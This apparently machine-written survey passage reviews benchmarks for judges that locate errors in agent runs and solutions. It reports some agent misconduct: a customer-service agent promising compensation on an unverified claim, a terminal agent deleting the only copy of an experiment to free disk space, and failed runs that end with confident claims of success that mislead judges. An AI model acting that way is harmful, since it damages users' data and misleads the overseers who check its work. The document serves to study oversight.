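|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
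| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, already trained | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The planning data improved every model's scores outside mathematics, but those scores remained low. A Qwen model trained only on planning data scored 87.7 on planning problems, 18.4 on ProcessBench and 12.8 on the non-mathematics part of MR-Ben. Its ProcessBench score is close to the 19.2 that Chi and Wang obtained, so formal labels seem to work better as a supplement to human or mathematical labels than as a replacement.

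The F1 gains may also overstate how much the PRMs learned. In medicine, adding the planning data raised the share of errors the Llama PRM located from 14% to 25%, but lowered the share of sound solutions it accepted from 84% to 62%. Its F1 rose from 24.0 to 35.5 because F1 rewards balance between the two accuracies, while their simple average fell from 49 to 43. Lowering the threshold for reporting errors could have a similar effect even if the PRM had learned nothing new. The planning data also doubled the size of the training set, and the team did not test the effect of adding the same amount of mathematics data instead.

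### Formal labels for informal proofs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried to label ordinary mathematical prose with a formal checker. Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both English and Lean, and the result of the Lean check became the label for the English step. These labels are inexact because a Lean step can fail for technical reasons even when the mathematics is right. Claude Opus 5 audited 47 proofs labelled as flawed and found no error in 20 of them. The team then removed the types of failure that usually came from the formal notation. But in the two largest types they kept, Opus 5 had judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound.

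This noise may shrink as models get better at writing formal proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that stronger models' first errors in a simpler proof language tended to be in logic rather than syntax, though there were few failures.

Training on the Lean labels raised a Qwen3-4B judge's score from 48.2% to 74.7% on held-out proofs from the same procedure, where it had to label every step of a proof correctly. On ProcessBench, its F1 rose only from 74.3 to 74.9, and it finished behind the judge trained on human labels. Good formal labels barely helped it locate errors in short solutions, even within mathematics. However, the judge already scored reasonably well on ProcessBench before this training, so it had less to gain than the Llama model that started at 4.1.

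### What a solver can't teach

A formal problem lists all the facts that a solution may use, and a step is wrong if it does not follow from them. In biology or medicine, the mistake is often a false statement of fact. For example, if a problem listed the false claim about mitosis as a premise, a solver would accept the earlier argument about sperm cells. Only a judge with some knowledge of biology could reject it.

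Formal training may still help a judge apply knowledge it already has. In one of Pisano and Navigli's examples, a step in a medical solution confuses what RNA is made of with what it does in protein synthesis. Adding planning data to the PRM's training made it give that step a lower score. None of the planning problems is about biology, so the knowledge must have come from the model's earlier training.

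## Wrong steps by agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools may search the web, call functions, change records and talk to customers. Its first wrong step is harder to define than a proof's, because an agent may reasonably try something that fails, and may do damage that it can't undo. Thinking still helps most judges find that step. Researchers ran six models with thinking on and off, and five gained between 4 and 11 points with it on, though one of these gains almost disappeared when the model was tested again. The sixth model, GPT-5.2, did slightly worse with thinking on.

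### A customer who says she is a Gold member

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run at an airline's help desk. A customer with a delayed flight says she is a Gold member and wants the highest possible compensation. Her record, which the agent has not yet opened, lists her as a regular member. The table shows the agent's eight steps, with labels from human annotators and two models. A correct step gets +1 and a wrong one −1.

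| Agent's step | Humans | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greets the customer | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Asks for her user ID, reservation and flight date | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Looks up the flight and finds that it is delayed | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Offers her, "as a Gold member", a $50 certificate once she has rebooked | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5. Looks up her record | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6. Points out that she is a regular member and refuses to go above $50 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
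| 7. Transfers her to a human agent | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 8. Tells her about the transfer | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Step 4 is wrong because the agent relied on the customer's claim when it could have checked it. The agent then looked at the record and corrected itself, and the annotators counted the run as a success. If the agent had issued a certificate straight away, it might not have been able to take it back. Fan, Chen and colleagues give wrongly sent emails and deleted files as examples of mistakes that an agent can't reverse, whereas a model that notices a mistake in a proof can go back and try again.

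An agent also has to explore, because it often can't know in advance what will work. Opening a valid web address that returns an error page isn't a mistake, even though it achieves nothing, but opening the same address repeatedly is.

An agent's final reply may show no trace of a wrong step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible, and its reply is the same as in the correct run. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four such types. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from correct ones. When given all the steps and told to check each one, it flagged every fault of these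 types and none of 100 correct runs.

The same judge was poor at checking what the agent told the customer. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always caught one of these promises, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Gemini-3-Flash made a similar mistake in the airline run, where the error was in a message, not a tool call.

Some faults have no obvious location. If an agent stops too early, the mistake is a step it never took. Mohammadi labels the last step the agent took as the mistake, so a judge that names the missing step gets no credit for the location.

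### AgentProcessBench

Fan, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *ReCode*, collected 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps by agents. The tasks come in equal numbers from four existing benchmarks:

- HotpotQA: questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- GAIA: harder research questions that require web searches and sometimes local files.
- BFCL: tasks in which the agent calls functions over several turns.
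- τ²-Bench: customer service conversations in which the agent has to follow a company's policy.

Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted each of the 200 tasks and succeeded in 472 of the 1,000 runs. On HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error was often in the first step, for example a badly formed tool call or a poor search strategy. On τ²-Bench, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misread a new request.

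Annotators labelled each step +1 if it was correct and clearly advanced the task, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was neutral. Neutral steps include reasonable exploration, redundant restatements and failures that the agent couldn't have avoided.

After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. This is why the steps after the promise in the airline run are correct again. Without the correction in step 5, a later step that relied on her Gold status would also have got −1.

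Two people with computer science degrees labelled each run separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767. They probably agreed less often on where the first error was, since one disputed step can change it and an average run has 8.5 steps.

The annotators also saw official solutions and suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which might have influenced them. Fan, Chen and colleagues compared the final labels with the suggestions and found agreement of only 66.9% to 72.1%, depending on the model, so the annotators did not just copy any one model. Two annotators who saw the same suggestions could still have made the same mistakes. If the suggestions had strongly shaped the labels, though, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 should have had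 an advantage as judges, but Gemini-3-Flash, which supplied no suggestions, scored higher than both.

### First-error accuracy

The benchmark has two scores. Step accuracy is the share of all steps to which the judge gives the same label as the annotators. First-error accuracy looks only at the first −1 in each run:

first-error accuracy = runs in which the judge's first −1 matches the annotators' / all runs

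If neither the judge nor the annotators give any step a −1, the run also counts as a match.

The airline run shows how much the two scores can differ. Gemini-3-Flash labelled seven of the eight steps correctly but missed the only error, so it gets no credit for first-error accuracy. GPT-5.2 labelled only five correctly but put its first −1 on the right step, so it gets full credit. GPT-5.2 also wrongly concluded that the whole run had failed.

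A judge can score well on step accuracy without finding any wrong steps. The benchmark's published statistics imply that a judge that approved every step would average about 58% across the four sources, and five of the 20 judges scored lower than that. On BFCL, it would score about 77%, and only Gemini-3-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 with thinking on scored higher.

A judge that never reports an error would have a first-error accuracy equal to the share of runs with no wrong step. Fan, Chen and colleagues don't give this share, but only 47% of the runs succeeded, and some of those contain wrong steps. The share is therefore below 47% if every failed run contains a wrong step. The weakest judges scored between 37% and 41%, so they may have been no better than a judge that never reports an error.

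### Thinking off and on

The next table shows first-error accuracy averaged over the four sources, followed by the gain from thinking on each source.

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 44.1 | +5.2 | −3.2 | +10.4 | +4.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 46.0 | +5.3 | +0.8 | +9.2 | +8.0 | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2 | 59.6 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +8.0 |
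| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.8 | 62.4 | +5.6 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +16.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 55.0 | 65.8 | +10.8 | +0.4 | +12.0 | +23.2 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.3 | 57.5 | −0.8 | +3.6 | +4.4 | −8.4 | −2.8 |

Thinking made little difference on HotpotQA, where the runs are short and most judges already did fairly well. Gains were larger on the other three sources, but the source that benefited most varied by model. Each source has only 250 runs, so differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

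The averages are steadier, but they also depend on the test setup. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the original study, reports a new score of 41.5 for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, down from 46.0. That is less than a point above the original score with thinking off. Nearly all of the drop came from GAIA and BFCL, the two sources on which thinking had seemed to help this model most. The researchers did not retest the model with thinking off, so the gain in their setup is unknown. Gains of around five points on this benchmark are therefore uncertain for any single model, though it is encouraging that five of the six models improved.

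Thinking also helped with a practical task, choosing the best of eight runs on GAIA questions. Fan, Chen and colleagues had judges first pick the runs that seemed successful and then choose among those by their step labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the chosen runs had the right answer for 49.1% of questions with thinking off, the same as a majority vote, and 64.2% with thinking on. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so thinking gained eight questions.

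### Comparison with mathematics

In mathematics, Sun and colleagues found that thinking added 19.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.4 for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On agent runs, it added 5.2, 5.3 and 4.4 points respectively. The ratio of the agent gain to the mathematics gain, about 0.3 for the Qwen models and 3.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, is not a meaningful measure of transfer.

The reason is that the mathematics scores are localization F1 scores, which rise steeply when a judge improves the lower of its two accuracies, on flawed and on sound solutions. First-error accuracy is the share of all runs that the judge gets right. Suppose thinking raises a judge's accuracy on flawed runs from 10% to 30%, while its accuracy on sound runs stays at 90%. Its F1 rises by 27 points, from 18 to 45. If 60% of the runs are flawed, the same improvement raises its first-error accuracy by only 12 points, from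 42 to 54.

The Qwen models' smaller gains on agent runs therefore don't prove that less of the improvement carried over. DeepSeek's larger gain on agent runs also doesn't prove that thinking helps it more with agents than with mathematics, especially since it scored about 80 in mathematics with thinking off and had less room to improve there. But the comparison shows that a model can gain from thinking on agent runs even if it gains almost nothing in mathematics.

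### Why thinking did not help GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 scored higher with thinking on than with it off on the two sets of research questions, but lower on BFCL and τ²-Bench, where the agent handles several turns of requests. GPT-5.2-Chat, a separate chat version, scored 13.6 points higher than the thinking version on BFCL and 4.8 points higher on τ²-Bench.

Fan, Chen and colleagues guess that OpenAI optimised the chat version for dialogue, while current thinking models may be better suited to complex single-turn problems. This can't be true of thinking models in general, because Gemini-3-Flash gained 23.2 points on BFCL and Kimi-K2.5 gained 16.4 on τ²-Bench. It also doesn't explain why the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 did better with thinking off.

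Another possibility is that thinking made GPT-5.2 too strict. Its step accuracy on BFCL also fell, from 71.6% to 64.9%. About three quarters of BFCL steps are correct, so a judge that raises more objections will usually lose accuracy. The prompt tells judges to mark dependent steps as wrong too, so one false alarm can lead a judge to reject correct steps later in the run. Fan, Chen and colleagues list "overthinking" among the common errors of judges in general, where a judge rejects a correct step because it over-interprets a rule or imagines a constraint.

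*OSReward* (2026) tested how well 27 judges could tell whether agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. It too places GPT-5.2 in a small group of strict judges, which catch more failures than most but also reject more successful runs.

Strictness explains the τ²-Bench results less well. With thinking, GPT-5.2's step accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.2%, but its first-error accuracy fell by 2.8 points. That fall is seven runs out of 250 and could be chance, while the 21-run fall on BFCL is more likely to be real.

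### Approving wrong and neutral steps

Most judges err in the other direction. Fan, Chen and colleagues examined the labels of Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in detail and found that both models gave +1 too often. The Qwen model did so more often, which was the main reason for its lower accuracy.

*OSReward* reports the same tendency in verdicts on whole runs. Judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, whereas changing which screenshots the judges saw changed it by less than half a point. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can therefore easily mislead them. More thinking helped the weakest judge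 by a few points and the strongest hardly at all. On AgentProcessBench, by contrast, Gemini-3-Flash, one of the stronger judges, gained the most.

Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Their value often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores a page it has found. Judges most often mistook them for correct steps. This lowers step accuracy but not first-error accuracy, which counts neutral (0) and correct (+1) steps the same way. Mistaking a neutral step for a wrong one is more serious, because the judge then reports an error before the real one, or in a run that has none. Neutral steps make up only about 3% to 10% of steps, depending on the source and whether the run succeeded, so they can't account for most of the judges' mistakes.

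### Training judges on agent runs

Fan, Cong and colleagues trained judges without step labels. Each judge reasons about a run, labels each step and predicts whether the run succeeded, but its reward depends only on the success prediction. On agent runs, this training raised first-error accuracy by 2.5 points for a non-thinking version of Qwen3-4B and 5.4 points for a thinking version. In mathematics, the same method raised their localization F1 by 13.9 and 24.9 points, respectively.

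The two metrics differ here too, but Fan, Cong and colleagues also see a real difference between the fields. Judging a mathematical answer usually means checking its steps. An agent may fail without taking a clearly wrong step, because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or searched in the wrong places. The method also raised Qwen3-8B's score from 41.5 to 46.0, but the model had already scored 46.0 in the original study without such training.

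PRMs trained on mathematics seem to be of little use for agents. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Many of the open language models and of the PRMs trained on mathematics or web navigation struggled to exceed 55%. Li and colleagues also trained three PRMs on tool use, which did much better. However, the two that learned from worked examples overfitted, and their accuracy dropped by 20.4% and 13.6% on types of task absent from their training data. The third, trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, also improved on unfamiliar tasks.

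## Finding the decisive error in failed multi-agent runs

When several agents work on one task, a failed run often contains more than one mistake, and a developer wants to know which one caused the failure. Language models have been poor at this. The best reasoning model tested in 2025 identified the right step in about 14% of the long runs in an early benchmark, and a 2026 model given the whole log did worse. Higher scores have come mostly from training judges on failed runs and from narrowing the search the judges have to do. Longer reasoning may also help, but few experiments have tested it.

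### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark, which they call Who&When. (They are a different team from the one behind *ContextPRM*.) It contains only failed runs, and the judge has to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

t* = min { t : Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0 }

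Here Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. In an invented example, a team of agents has to find out when a museum closes on Fridays:

1. A planning agent passes the question to a web agent.
2. The web agent misspells the museum's name and finds nothing.
3. It corrects the spelling and finds the museum's page.
4. It copies the closing time for Saturday.
5. A checking agent compares the answer with the page and approves it.
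6. The planning agent gives the user the wrong time.

The first mistake is at step 2, but the web agent recovered from it, so the decisive error is at step 4. However, the formal definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step. Taken literally, it implies that correcting step 2 would also fix step 4, which would make step 2 decisive.

The annotators followed a looser rule. They chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and then the step where it went wrong. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. They worked from the logs, whereas in some later experiments researchers restarted the systems with a step corrected.

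The 184 failures come from 127 systems. In 126 of the failures, a program assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system with specialised agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure. To judge a web search, they had to visit the pages and check whether the information was there. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

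Every run failed, so a judge never has to decide whether there is an error. Step accuracy, the share of logs in which the judge names the labelled step, therefore can't be compared with localization F1 or first-error accuracy.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge sees one more step at a time, and the search ends when it first reports an error.
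- Binary search: the judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Small error rates add up in both binary search and step-by-step judging. Binary search of a 32-step log needs five correct decisions in a row, so a judge that is right 60% of the time would find the decisive step in only 8% of logs. Step-by-step judging ends at the first false alarm, and the risk of one grows with the length of the log, as it does for PRMs on long solutions.

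The table shows GPT-4o's step accuracy, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Procedure | Short logs, no answer | Short logs, with answer | Magentic-One, no answer | Magentic-One, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 13.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 16.6 | 24.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

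When GPT-4o wasn't given the answer, it located the decisive error in the short logs no better than chance. Reading the whole log at once gave the worst step accuracy but the best agent accuracy, with GPT-4o naming the responsible agent in 51 to 55% of cases. On the Magentic-One logs, this method also came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. Some of the misses may be counting errors, since GPT-4o had to count the steps itself, using the numbering rules in the prompt.

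In Zhang and colleagues' figures, having the correct answer lowered step accuracy in two cases and made no difference in a third, although they write that it helped in every case. It helped considerably on the short logs when GPT-4o searched step by step or by repeatedly halving the log. On the Magentic-One logs, it changed the result by at most one log.

All three procedures did worse on longer logs, and their step accuracy was close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a random guess is right 10% of the time in a ten-step log and 1% in a hundred-step log. The step-by-step procedure's accuracy dropped most, as one would expect if false alarms end its search too early.

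### Reasoning models on 58 logs

Zhang and colleagues also tested two early reasoning models on the Magentic-One logs. The table gives step accuracy, with the approximate number of logs in brackets. GPT-4o's figures are averages of its results with and without the answer.

| Procedure | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.4 (2 to 3) | 10.3 (6) | 3.4 (2) |
| Step by step | 7.9 (4 to 5) | 13.8 (8) | 6.9 (4) |

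With either procedure, o1 found three or four more errors than GPT-4o, and R1 found about as many as GPT-4o. This is only weak evidence that o1 is better at the task, and no evidence that reasoning models in general are. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the step-by-step test with GPT-4o and found that its score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, or one and a half logs. Zhang and colleagues also had to reword the prompt for o1, because OpenAI had flagged the original under its usage policy.

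Judges seem to do better when they give even a short explanation. When Zhang and colleagues stopped asking GPT-4o for its reasons, its step-by-step accuracy on the short logs fell by 4.4 points.

### Later scores on the same logs

Several later judges did much better on Who&When. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report the scores below in *ASCon*, except those in the first two rows and the first StepFinder row. They did not train any part of their own system on Who&When.

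| Judge | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, all at once | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, narrowing the range first (SDBL) | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all at once | 31.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on other failed runs | 30.2 | 20.7 |
| StepFinder, as reported by Zhu and colleagues | 29.6 | 23.0 |
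| StepFinder, as tested by Jiang and colleagues | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| ASCon | 23.8 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's hints | 48.4 | 32.8 |

Better general models explain some of the improvement on short logs, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o with the same procedure. They don't explain the improvement on the 58 Magentic-One logs, where each model found the error in only 2.

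SDBL, which first picks out a suspicious part of the log and then looks for the error there, helped on both. With SDBL, even the small GPT-4o mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro reading the whole log at once.

Training helped too, but the results depend heavily on the setup. StepFinder is a small neural network that takes in each step as a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how likely that step is to have caused the failure. It has a built-in preference for early steps. Zhu and colleagues trained the version for the Magentic-One logs on 2,604 synthetic failures, each a new run written by a language model with a known error. It scored 23.0 in their test but 5.2 in Jiang and colleagues' test. AgenTracer, a language model trained for the same task, had a published score of 20.7 but scored 8.6 in Jiang and colleagues' test. Differences in training data may explain StepFinder's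 drop, but tuning can also easily change scores on 58 logs. Zhu and colleagues' versions of StepFinder scored from 16.7 to 23.0, depending on which measure they had tuned it for.

ASCon is also a small network, trained on 3,208 runs on coding, mathematics and general tasks. It combines information about each step, the neighbouring steps and the agent that took the step. Alone, it found 7 of the 58 errors. When Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro ASCon's probability for every step, the larger model found 19.

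DeepSeek may have been good at choosing among a few likely steps even though it could not find them unaided. But the input with hints also numbered the steps, so the model no longer had to count them. Testing numbered steps without the probabilities would show how much of the gain came from the numbering.

### What the logs leave out

Fuller logs can't explain higher scores on Who&When, because its logs have stayed the same. They record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, concluded that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures from these logs. (This is not the team that tested PRMs on code.)

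They collected 220 new failures with complete records from Magentic-One, from a program that assembles teams, and from a single agent for software tasks. They then removed parts of the records to see how much each part mattered. The judges in the table had the correct answer and either read the whole log at once or used tools to look up parts of it.

| Record | All at once | With lookup tools |
|---|---|---|
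| Complete | 28% | 30% |
| Without system descriptions and settings | 21% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 18% | 19% |
| Without either | 16% | 17% |

Giving the judge complete records raised step accuracy by 12 or 13 points, a clearer gain than any from newer models on the Magentic-One logs. The judge and the failures were the same, so the gain must come from the better information. Letting the judge rerun the system to check suspected errors added another 3 points.

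Reading the whole log at once beat both the step-by-step procedure and binary search here, unlike in Who&When, so neither is reliably better than reading the whole log. Giving judges the correct answer helped more consistently, adding about 4 to 6 points with each of the five procedures tested. Reasoning models again had no clear advantage. GPT-4o was among the better judges, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, while the smaller Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B did worse.

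Early errors were the hardest to find. Judges located 8% of the errors that occurred in the first third of a Magentic-One run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search based on it fails, whereas a late error often leaves evidence, such as a page that contradicts the answer.

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently, as the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. In the museum example, they would therefore label step 5, where the checking agent approves the wrong time. Steps 4 and 5 are both defensible labels, but a judge that picks step 4 would be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

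### TRAIL: listing every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked judges to find all the errors in a run and name their types. Their benchmark has 148 runs with 841 labelled errors. Some runs come from a team of agents answering GAIA questions, and the rest from a single agent fixing software problems from SWE-bench. Each run's record is divided into spans, each covering one operation such as a model call or a tool call. About 42% of the errors are formatting mistakes or ignored instructions, many of which would not have decided the outcome.

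The next table gives two scores as percentages. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) defines localization accuracy as the share of flagged spans that contain a labelled error. Joint accuracy also requires the right error type. The first three rows are the original 2025 results.

| Judge | GAIA, localization | GAIA, joint | SWE-bench, localization | SWE-bench, joint |
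|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3, high effort | 53.5 | 9.2 | runs too long | runs too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, whole run | 29.2 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3 | 61.6 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

Deshpande and colleagues also ran o3 at three levels of reasoning effort on the GAIA runs. Localization accuracy rose from 33.1 at low effort to 37.3 at medium and 53.5 at high. Joint accuracy, which requires getting both the location and the type of error right, rose from 7.1 to 10.4, then fell to 9.2. More reasoning thus helped o3 locate errors but had little effect on joint accuracy.

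Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, testing their own framework, had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately. The framework also checked for problems across the whole run, such as repeated tool calls. GPT-5.4 did far better this way than when it read the whole run at once, and no run was too long to judge.

The localization scores probably exaggerate the improvement, partly because they don't penalise a judge for missing errors. F1 for error types, which does penalise misses, rose less, from 43 to 55 on GAIA and from 50 to 70 on SWE-bench. The published counts also imply that flagging spans at random would score about 39 for localization on GAIA and 19 on SWE-bench, so GPT-5.4 did worse than chance when it read whole runs. It recognised the types of error in a run fairly well, so it may have had trouble reporting locations, which required copying a 16-character identifier for each span from a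 very long record. A system that judges spans separately already has each span's location.

The labels can also be inconsistent. In one run, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators marked two of these errors on the tool call and the next two on the model call that produced the arguments. A judge that always marked the model call would identify the cause every time but get credit for only half of these errors.

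## First mistakes in long software, terminal and science runs

Agents that repair software or work in a computer's terminal often run for dozens of steps, and an early mistake may not show until much later. In a benchmark called Traverse, none of six large general models located the first mistake in more than a third of the flawed software or terminal runs. Special training helps, and so does giving the model that checks the run a better view of it. Traverse does not show whether longer reasoning would also help.

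### What Traverse counts as a mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 steps in total. Of these runs, 600 are attempts to fix reported bugs in real software (SWE-bench), 721 are terminal tasks (TerminalBench), and 102 are bioinformatics data analyses (BixBench). The software and terminal runs average 32 and 34 steps, respectively, and the longest has 200. The science runs average only 9.

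Annotators judged the agent's thoughts and actions but not the computer's responses. A step is an error if it meets three conditions:

1. It commits the agent to a decision or changes something, and does not just read.
2. It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
3. It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes on some dates. It opens an unrelated file, which is not an error because it only reads the file. It then runs a test whose output shows that the program received an empty date, but it rewrites the time-zone code. The rewrite is an error because the output pointed to a different cause. If the agent hadn't seen that output and the bug report had mentioned time zones, the same rewrite would have been a reasonable guess rather than an error.

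Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. For software and terminal runs, the team also checked the labels against those in two existing collections, TRAIL and CodeTraceBench. For science runs, the annotators saw suggestions from language models but were told to check every step themselves.

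The definition covers only damage to the task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved. In a separate safety audit, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, 54% of which the annotators had marked as correct steps.

### Six judges

Each judge read a whole run and gave the number of the first wrong step, or said there was none. The next table shows how often the judges located the first mistake in flawed runs and how often they accepted runs that had no labelled mistake. The second rate follows from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report.

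| Judge | Software, located | Software, accepted | Terminal, located | Terminal, accepted | Science, located | Science, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 52% | 29.9% | 30% | 57.9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 45% | 32.3% | 21% | 63.2% | 89% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 46% | 22.7% | 38% | 52.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 61% | 27.7% | 28% | 36.8% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 66% | 32.2% | 42% | 50.0% | 94% |
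| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 83% | 24.6% | 49% | 39.5% | 100% |

By these figures, the best localization F1 is about 35 for software, 36 for terminal tasks and 74 for science, compared with 80 to 85 for leading models on ProcessBench. Many misses were close. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 22% of the flawed software runs and came within three steps in 49%.

The judges also differed in how readily they reported a mistake. On software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed runs and 55% of the others, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the flawed runs and 17% of the others. Rahman and colleagues describe these as opposite biases, but a judge's strictness also depended on the task. On terminal runs, Opus flagged 92% of the flawed runs and 51% of the others.

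The best judges were hardly better at noticing failures than a judge that flagged every run, as measured by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They scored 88 on terminal runs and 70 on software runs. Flagging every run would score 86 on terminal runs, because three quarters of them contain a labelled mistake, and 68 on software runs. Rahman and colleagues rely on the judges' F1 scores to conclude that noticing a failure is much easier than locating it.

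The study did not test whether more reasoning effort helps the judges, as it helped o3 in Deshpande and colleagues' web research runs. It also left out Fable 5, the best judge of physics solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' test.

### Flawed runs that succeeded

An agent can still solve its task in a run that contains a labelled mistake. In the larger set of 2,518 runs that Traverse comes from, agents solved the task in 72% of the flawed software runs and 19% of the flawed terminal runs. Software agents may recover more often because they can see from a failing test that something is wrong.

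The agent also failed in 588 runs that had no single identifiable mistake. The published percentages imply that, among runs without a labelled mistake, the agent failed in about half of the terminal runs, a quarter of the software runs, and 14 of the 64 science runs.

This can affect the judges' scores because the prompt defines an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents a correct solution. A judge could lose credit for reporting no error in a run that succeeded but has a labelled mistake. It could also be marked as raising a false alarm when it notices a real failure in a run with no labelled mistake. All 14 science runs of this kind are in the benchmark. If the benchmark's software and terminal runs have a similar mix to the larger set, part of the apparent bias arises because the labels don't match the question the judges were given. Scoring the judges separately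 on runs where the label and the outcome agree would show how large that part is.

### Run length and the position of the mistake

Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher scores in science to its shorter runs. They also report that within each field, judges' guesses were furthest from the labelled step in the longest runs. That is partly unavoidable, since a guess can be fifty steps off only in a run with more than fifty steps. Length can't explain the difference between software and terminal runs. Flawed terminal runs are longer on average than flawed software runs (35 steps against 28), but all six judges located more of the mistakes in the terminal runs.

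The position of the mistake may matter more. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) studied 102 failed coding runs averaging 52 steps. They kept only runs that failed exactly one test, to make a single cause more likely. Two annotators marked the decisive error in each run, with a kappa of 0.78. When the annotators corrected the marked step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue, it succeeded every time, though correcting a different step might also have worked.

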